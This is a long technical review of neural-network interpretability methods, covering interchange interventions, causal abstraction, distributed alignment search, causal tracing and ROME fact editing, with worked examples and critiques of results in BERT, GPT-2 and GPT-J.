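BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, but a greedy search found four separate subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap matched in both directions. Together, these subsets make up about 9% of the dataset. The search was greedy because finding the largest such subset is computationally infeasible.

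### What a partial match supports

These subsets are too large to be noise. Geiger and colleagues calculate that if each pair of examples matched with probability one half, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$.

Besides noise, a location with no effect on BERT's output could produce a large consistent subset. Every swap between examples with the same lexrel would match, because the algorithm predicts no change. Half the dataset has each value of lexrel, so the subset could contain over 1,300 examples. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by accepting only subsets that contain both values, where some swaps must reverse the answer. A subset with more of these reversals is stronger evidence, but the researchers say only that there were many.

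The result therefore supports only the claim that, on certain examples, one vector in BERT plays the role that the algorithm gives to lexrel. The largest subset involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct hyponyms (more specific words), so BERT may work this way for some families of related words. But the search chose the subsets after the swaps, and no experiment tested whether new examples from the same families would also match.

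The failures elsewhere are also hard to interpret, because BERT might store lexrel at another location, at different locations for different inputs, or in only part of a vector. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of entailment and negation, which is fair if readers take "partially" seriously. They also acknowledge that the method had no formal grounding yet.

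### Quantified sentences

Geiger and colleagues supplied that grounding in 2021 and tried the method on a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Its sentences come from a template with two quantifiers ("every", "some", "no" or "not every") and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation, as in "Every silly professor sells not every book". The algorithm compares corresponding words in the two sentences, then combines the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences.

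For example, "Every baker eats some stale bread" implies "Every baker eats some bread", because "stale bread" is more specific than "bread". Replacing this object relation with one from a source pair whose first phrase is more general changes the algorithm's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". The network's answer should change in the same way if the researcher has patched the right location.

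A BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, and an LSTM reached 46.3%. The training data included labelled pairs of phrases for every intermediate step of the algorithm, and without these pairs BERT's accuracy was 54.5%. BERT had therefore learned the algorithm's intermediate results from explicit examples, but the training did not require it to use them when judging whole sentences.

For each location, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and tried swaps between all one million ordered pairs. The score was the size of the largest subset they found in which every swap matched the algorithm and at least one swap should change the answer. BERT matched on a sizeable subset for almost all the phrase relations in the algorithm, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was the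 fourth-layer vector at the first sentence's object adjective.

The comparison shows that the test can fail, but we would hardly expect an LSTM that has not learned the task to carry out the right algorithm. The scoring is also lenient, since one swap that should change the answer is enough to qualify a large subset. Geiger and colleagues tested each phrase relation separately, so the results do not show that BERT works through the whole algorithm in order.

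Probes were much less discriminating, and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure did not help, for reasons given in the appendix. Whole phrases had too many word combinations to memorise, so probes performed at chance on the control task, and subtracting this control accuracy did not change the pattern. Quantifiers and negation had so few combinations that the control probes memorised them all, and selectivity was near zero.

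### Constructive abstraction

The 2021 study's formal definition comes from Beckers and Halpern's earlier work on causal models. It starts with an alignment, which assigns a separate group of the network's activations to each variable in the algorithm and includes a function $\tau$ that translates each group's values into values of its variable. Some activations can be left unassigned.

The algorithm $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention that sets activations $I$ to values $i$:

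$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the researcher first translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. Both must give the same result. In the adding network that passed the test, pair-sum corresponds to $x+y$ and last to $z$, while total is unassigned.

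The algorithm can be much simpler than the network. Two groups of activations may have many connections between them even though the corresponding variables have none, as long as those connections don't change the results of the interventions.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks any alignment down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and treating several values of a variable as the same. The last operation can easily discard something the network uses, and one of the paper's examples appears to do so. In it, a network finds the larger of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ by adding three activations, $\max(a-b, 0)$, $\max(b-a, 0)$ and $a+b$, and halving the total. The proposed algorithm replaces the first two activations with a yes-or-no variable for whether $a$ is larger, then returns $a$ or $b$ accordingly.

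The algorithm and the network give the same output on every input, but their outputs can differ after a swap. With a base input of (5, 3) and a source input of (1, 9), the algorithm takes "no" from the source and returns $b$, which is 3. The network takes the values 0 and 8 from the source and returns (0 + 8 + 8) / 2 = 8. The network uses how far apart the numbers are as well as which is larger, so the algorithm isn't a constructive abstraction of the network.

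*Causal Abstraction* also describes many other methods in these terms. For example, causal mediation analysis corresponds to an algorithm with three variables in a chain. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) unify several competing definitions of abstraction using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and composition. They also propose a stricter, mechanism-level version of constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares what the network and the algorithm do under interventions, and the stricter version also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to its own arrangement of parts in the network. They leave open how often real examples meet this condition.

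### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure of partial success. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which unlike the largest-subset score counts every swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

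Their example is a small network for the logical operation AND, which is true only when both of its inputs $p$ and $q$ are true. The hypothesis is that activation $H_1$ stores $p$ and $H_2$ stores $q$. The network answers "true" if $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ is above zero:

| Input $(p, q)$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
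| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four outputs are correct. But if we patch $H_1$ from a run on (1, 0) into a base run on (0, 1), the algorithm has $p = 1$ and $q = 1$ and outputs "true", while the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which gives 32 swaps. The network fails on 6 of them, so its IIA is 81.25%.

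An activation with no effect would score nearly as high. If every swap left the network's answer unchanged, the network would still match the algorithm on 24 of the 32 swaps, an IIA of 75%. This baseline depends on how often the algorithm predicts a change, so an IIA figure means little unless the baseline is reported with it.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

IIA can also be a training goal. In interchange intervention training, the researcher chooses an algorithm and decides where the network should store each variable. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its output after a swap matches the algorithm's. In the AND example, one training step raises IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

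Geiger and colleagues tried this on an image task. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the digit in the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set leaves out certain digits in certain positions, and the test set contains them. The table gives results on the test set in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
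| Standard, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Interchange intervention training, plus predicting each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the missing combinations in some form. Swapping digits in the images alone raised accuracy to 90.9%. When interchange intervention training swapped activations only between matching positions, so that a digit never moved from one corner to another, accuracy was 0.09%.

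On MQNLI, extra training sentences gave BERT perfect accuracy but a very low IIA for the chosen location, while interchange intervention training brought both close to 100%. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they match an algorithm. However, interchange intervention training builds a network with a known structure and does not reveal how an ordinary network works.

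### Distributed alignment search

Both early studies swapped whole vectors, which is too coarse if a vector stores several variables. Swapping single neurons may not work either, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem with another AND network. Its two activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

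$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. For a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1), taking $p$ from the source should make the answer "true". Copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". But rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers $p$ and $q$ exactly. If the researcher does this for both runs, replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, and then undoes the rotation, the network answers "true". The same procedure works for every pair of inputs.

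Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation so that swapping those dimensions makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the swap replaces the base activation $h_b$ with:

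$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. This changes the base run only along $v$. A later version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. For this algorithm, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% in the first layer. The best alignment with unrotated neurons reached 73%, and chance is about 50%. An alternative algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object reached at most 55%.

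They then returned to MoNLI and used DAS to find 256 dimensions for the word relation and 256 for negation in layer 9 of a BERT model, again with an IIA of 100%. The closest unrotated alignment reached 51%. The paper also reports a brute-force search over unrotated neurons, but all nine scores are identical to those for the equality network, which suggests a copying error.

BERT's perfect score did not show whether it had stored the relation between the two words or only the words themselves. A second rotation could split the 256 dimensions for the relation into two parts that held the words' identities, with an IIA of 98%. Copying both words also copies everything needed to work out their relation, so BERT could pass the test even if it computed the relation only in a later layer. The vector that Geiger, Richardson and Potts identified in 2020 might likewise hold words rather than a relation.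 In the equality network, the same check did not find the first object's identity, so that network seems to have computed equality by the first layer.

The reported scores are also somewhat optimistic. They are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotations.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because a larger space contains more accidental structure to exploit. They take this as a sign that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. That holds for the small networks, but the wide ones show that a search over a large enough space can partly fit an algorithm to a network that does not carry it out.

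### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified how this can happen in trained networks. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input $x$ unchanged. It has three activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, with output weights of 0, 2 and 1. The first activation is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

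Now patch along the direction halfway between the disconnected and the dormant activation, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, $h_3$ copied from input 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ copied | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 3, patched along $v$ | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The last patch gives exactly the output expected from a direction that carries $x$. But it does so by using the difference in $h_1$ to set $h_2$ to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Copying both activations in full leaves the output unchanged.

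Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John, then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this position in two places, the feed-forward block of layer 8 and the residual stream just after it. The earlier work had found no significant role for the feed-forward block. The table shows how far each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

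| Patch | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |

In the feed-forward block, patching along the learned direction has a large effect even though patching the whole activation has almost none. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activation space is disconnected from the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the learned direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If GPT-2 used this direction, removing that part should not have reduced the effect. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem and treat the direction found there as a success.

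Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

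The first objection has some force. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in the three-activation network, because rotating the activations gives $v$ the role of the genuine direction. But they argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. That distinction seems reasonable in the GPT-2 case, where the feed-forward block as a whole contributes almost nothing. The two sides also overlap, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply to the illusion paper, as one of that paper's authors, although the 2023 version names only Makelov, Lange and Nanda.

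### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by $g \cdot \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is split into a part $\Delta_v$ along the learned direction and a remainder $\Delta_r$ at right angles to it, then:

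$$g \cdot \Delta = g \cdot \Delta_v + g \cdot \Delta_r$$

Patching the learned part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remainder has an effect of the opposite sign. In the three-activation network, patching along $v$ changes the output by +4 and patching along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −4, so copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, the same approximation implies that the remainder has an effect of about −55%.

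DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a more confident answer even after the patch has matched the total effect, meaning the effect of changing the whole input. On a movie-review task with a small Qwen model, patching the DAS direction just before the output had three times the total effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the total effect, and the patch's effect was close to the total effect in all fourteen models they tested.

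Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at most locations, including some where whole-activation patching had no significant effect. IIA can hide this problem because it measures only which answer the model prefers, not how strongly.

By this standard, even the successful result in Makelov and colleagues' study is inflated, since patching the residual-stream direction scores 140.7% and patching the whole activation scores 123.6%. This excess does not prove that the direction is wrong, but it does mean that a larger effect is not by itself better evidence. Researchers should report the result of patching the whole activation alongside the result for a learned direction.

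### How flexible an alignment can be

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of abstraction also permits other ways of translating between activations and variables. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues argued that the test is uninformative if the alignment can be any non-linear function, because it can then fit any algorithm to any network.

Even a linear alignment can be misleading, as the adding network that doesn't use pair-sum shows. Its activations are pair-sum, total and last, and it outputs total. Copying pair-sum has no effect, so the network failed the test for the algorithm that computes $x+y$ first. But a researcher could define the variable $x+y$ as total minus last, and keep last as a separate coordinate. For the base input (1, 2, 3), both coordinates are 3. Replacing the first with 9, its value for the source input (4, 5, 6), and converting back gives a total of 9 + 3 = 12,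 as the algorithm predicts.

The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the network now has an IIA of 100%. But the network never adds $x+y$ to $z$ at this stage; the addition happens in the conversion back to activations. A non-linear alignment has far more of this freedom. A swap often produces a combination of values that no ordinary input would, and a flexible enough alignment can map that combination to whatever activation gives the required answer.

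Allowing only rotations blocks this trick, since no rotation of the three activations passes the test for every pair of inputs. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight, perpendicular directions, so DAS could miss a variable stored in some other way. Linearity also doesn't remove the problem entirely. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues note that even a linear alignment can sometimes reach an IIA above the network's own accuracy, and suggest that the alignment may have learned the task itself. Geiger and colleagues ran the same search on a network with random weights in 2023, which gives some idea of how much of a score comes from the search.

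## Causal tracing: mediation analysis applied to factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find out which activations carry a fact while a model recalls it. Unlike an interchange intervention, causal tracing doesn't need a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. The method appeared in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, later published as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The paper describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

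### Three runs

Tracing a fact takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researcher stores the hidden state at every token and layer. A hidden state is the residual-stream vector that one layer passes to the next.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer.
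3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the researcher sets one hidden state back to its clean value and lets the later layers compute as usual.

Let $P$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability after restoring hidden state $h$. The total and indirect effects are:

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

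The noise is Gaussian. The first version of the paper set the noise level at 0.1 for GPT-2 XL, and the published version uses three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Arora (2023) gives this value as about 0.135 in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a notebook that reproduces the method.

In Arora's example, GPT-2 XL gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6% after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 2.6%, a total effect of 95 percentage points. The model still predicts a city, because "is in downtown" is intact, but its top predictions are now "Los" and "San", with "Seattle" third and Toronto and Chicago close behind. If restoring one hidden state brought "Seattle" back to 50% (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 47.4 points.

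The prompt has seven tokens and the model has 48 layers, so a full trace takes 336 restored runs. As with the neuron patches in the gender-bias study, the architecture determines some of the results in advance. Restoring the last layer's vector at "downtown", the final token, brings back the full 97.6%, while restoring it at any other token has no effect. A trace therefore always has a strong site at the end of the prompt in the top layers, and only strong sites elsewhere need explaining.

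### Average effects in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, so the average total effect was 18.5 points. The table gives the strongest average results from the paper's appendix, with layers numbered from 0:

| Restored in the corrupted run | Token | Layer | Average probability | Indirect effect (points) |
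|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last of the subject | 15 | 15.0% | 6.5 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | last of the subject | centred on 17 | 15.0% | 6.5 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | centred on 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 |

The main text of the published version gives the effect of a single hidden state as 8.7 points, which does not fit the 15.0% in the appendix. By either figure, restoring one vector at the end of the subject's name recovers between a third and a half of what the noise removed. Meng and colleagues considered the late site unsurprising and this early one a new discovery.

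Some concentration of the effect at the last subject token is expected, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and "le" is the first position at which it has processed all of "Space Needle". But "le" is also the last token with added noise, which could by itself make the token look important. Meng and colleagues checked this by corrupting one more token after the subject, and the early site remained.

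Many prompts depart from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, GPT-2 XL seems to have relied mainly on "Madame", which looks more like guessing from a French title than recalling a fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best location separately for each prompt, restoring a hidden state at the last subject token raised the average probability to 19.5%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because they chose each maximum after seeing the results.

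GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gave similar traces. Attention in its first layers mattered more, perhaps because a shallower model has fewer layers in which to combine information from the name's tokens.

### Windows of layers

A hidden state combines the outputs of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks (usually called MLPs in this literature). To find out which kind matters, Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of each kind separately. Restoring a single block's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers.

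The windows reveal effects that are too weak to see with single blocks. They also separate the two sites, with feed-forward blocks mattering most at the end of the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. However, they locate effects less precisely. The peak "at layer 17" is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22, and, as *But is it really in Rome?* points out, it does not identify a single layer that holds the fact.

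Restoring an activation also does not isolate the contribution of the weights that produced it. The clean output of layer 17 depends on everything the earlier layers computed from the uncorrupted name. A large effect from restoring that output shows that it carries useful information, but layer 17 may only be passing on or reshaping what it received.

### Severing the feed-forward blocks

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site depends on the feed-forward blocks above it. They restored a hidden state at the last subject token, as before, but held all the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restored state could then affect the answer only through paths that bypass those blocks. This is close to measuring path-specific effects, which Vig and colleagues had proposed.

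Freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the effect of restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers but made little difference in higher layers. Meng and colleagues infer that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and return facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

The two curves have to meet eventually, because freezing can only block a restored state from using the feed-forward blocks above it, and fewer of those remain towards the top. The evidence is that they meet in the middle layers, well before the last block. The window experiments show that restoring ten clean feed-forward outputs is enough to recover part of the answer. Freezing adds that a clean early state is of little use without those outputs.

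### What changed since the gender-bias study

Meng and colleagues took the indirect effect from Pearl and from Vig and colleagues. The corrupted prompt corresponds to "nurse" in Vig and colleagues' example, and the clean prompt to "man". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) accordingly treat causal tracing as another name for activation patching.

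If we regard the noise as the treatment, the restoration effect is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect of the noise with its sign reversed, because the mediator varies while the noise is present. It can differ from the effect of putting one corrupted state into a clean run.

Causal tracing also uses a much larger mediator, testing a whole vector at each token in turn instead of single neurons at the profession word. This makes sites with strong effects easy to see, but it cannot show which part of the vector matters.

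The output measure also changed, from the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities to the probability of one correct word. Differences in probability do not compound as ratios do, but the new measure does not compare the correct word with a wrong one. In the clean run of Arora's example, "Portland" is among the model's top three guesses. A hidden state that encoded only that the Space Needle is in the Pacific Northwest would raise the probability of both "Seattle" and "Portland", and the trace would show it as carrying the fact.

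Finally, causal tracing corrupts the subject with noise instead of swapping in a meaningful alternative, such as "man" for "nurse". Meng and colleagues also tried the older kind of swap. Copying single hidden states from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into one about Shaquille O'Neal changed the predicted sport from basketball to soccer, with strong effects at the same two sites.

*Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a replication on GPT-2 XL, found that traces depend on the amount of noise and that there is no obvious principled way to choose it. It used a noise level of 0.5, five times that of the first version, on about 40 prompts. Most prompts had a single corrupted token. Restoring that token's embedding must bring back the whole answer, so the informative part of the trace is the layer at which the effect moves to the end of the prompt. This happened around layers 7 to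 13 for memorised strings such as ".co.uk", layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases in plain English, and layers 25 to 35 for facts. The memorised strings were also easier for the model, so the difference may not be due to meaning alone.

### From location to editing

If the middle feed-forward blocks store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this idea, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$. The key $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower is the vector that enters this matrix at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix is:

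$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and directs the change away from them, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible.

Tracing determined that the edit goes in a middle-layer feed-forward block, with the key taken at the last subject token, but it did not determine the layer very precisely. The first version of the paper edited layer 15 of GPT-2 XL and the published version edited layer 18. In both versions, the stated reason is that the chosen layer is the centre of the feed-forward blocks' causal effect.

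In the first version's test on 7,500 false facts, the edits made the new object more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should not change, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower, the correct object was still more probable than the new one in 74.1% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the first two measures but left only 40.4% of the similar subjects correct.

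To test whether the location mattered, Meng and colleagues also edited the late site by fine-tuning attention weights at layer 33. The model often learned to repeat the new statement but almost never applied it to a rewording. They interpreted this as a difference between knowing a fact and saying a sentence. Since the two edits used different methods, the difference in results could come from the method instead of the location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that judging a location requires the best possible edit there. Meng and colleagues did not attempt one at the attention site in this experiment.

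*But is it really in Rome?* shows how narrow a successful edit can be. After ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model behaves as if nothing had changed unless the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". Asked about famous sights in Rome, it talks about the Colosseum, and it still mentions the tower in descriptions of Paris. ROME seems to change what the model retrieves for a name, which fits the key-value view, but this is only part of what a person would call the fact.

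In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues hypothesise that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 should succeed whether or not the original fact was stored there, so its success cannot confirm that causal tracing found the right location.

### Do traces predict where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each through the feed-forward blocks, restoring five layers at a time. Many facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score:

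$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new object}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the new object's probability as far as possible. If traces show where facts are stored, and editing works best there, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit at that layer. But the correlation between trace strength and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

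They also fitted regressions to all the layers together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained only 94.8%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving hardly any variation between facts for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and all the others. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other measures of success, including tests on rewordings and similar subjects, with another dataset, and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried three other editing methods, two of them forms of fine-tuning.

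They then changed the task to bring it closer to tracing. Besides inserting a false object, they tried to erase the true one, to strengthen it, and to restore the answer the model gives under noise. The task closest to tracing was "fact forcing", in which the prompt has a noised subject and the edit must make the model give the correct answer anyway. Tracing helped a little here, adding about 3 percentage points to the variance explained when the editing method was fine-tuning. Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

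Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing concerns which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing concerns which weights can change the answer. They also credit tracing with pointing to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, although nobody had tested that link for individual facts.

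This reading seems right. The result means that successful edits no longer count as confirmation of the storage hypothesis, but it does not cast doubt on the traces themselves. It also weakens the claim that engineers can use a trace to decide which layer to change.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers who have since tested the question rely on a trace alone to choose a layer, though some still find it a useful guide. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, cites Hase and colleagues as a reason to try edits at every layer. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about unlearning, where researchers try to remove knowledge by updating only selected parameters.

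Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where tracing effects had already weakened. Two other ways of locating factual recall agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain Dream's lower correlation. LLaDA's 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, whereas their correlations compare facts at a single layer.

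*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at locations with stronger traces, and calls tracing "actionable guidance". For spoken input, though, the traces of the first and last subject words selected the same layers, 27 to 29, and edits based on the first word did better. This result is evidence about the choice of word more than the choice of layer, and Hase and colleagues had already acknowledged that tracing might help in choosing the word.

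The gains from editing the layers chosen by causal tracing can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared this approach with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing raised the success rate from 94.77% to 95.22% and the score on a finer test of generalisation from 70.90 to 75.01. However, it lost more than two points on a finer test of whether unrelated knowledge survived. Choosing layers separately for each input did better than tracing on both finer tests.

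*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), by contrast, finds that most facts favour the same editing layer, whatever they are about, and looks for that layer with a gradient-based method. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' regressions, in which the layer mattered a great deal and the individual fact's trace hardly mattered. Other papers still use tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4 and particular instances in layers 13 to 15, so it edits the two ranges separately.

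The layer that causal tracing identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are single examples, but both prompts begin with the same three words, and in a model that reads from left to right, the activations at those words are identical in the two clean runs. If the model retrieves the fact while reading the name, it does so in the same way in both runs, and the four-layer shift must come from how the result is processed at the later words.

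## Path patching and the study of circuits

Causal tracing measures how much an activation matters to an answer, but it doesn't show which later components use that activation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) also tried to map those connections. They looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections responsible for one behaviour.

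### Mary, John and the logit difference

A typical prompt in their study is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one left.

Wang and colleagues measured the output by the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before the softmax function, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

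$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

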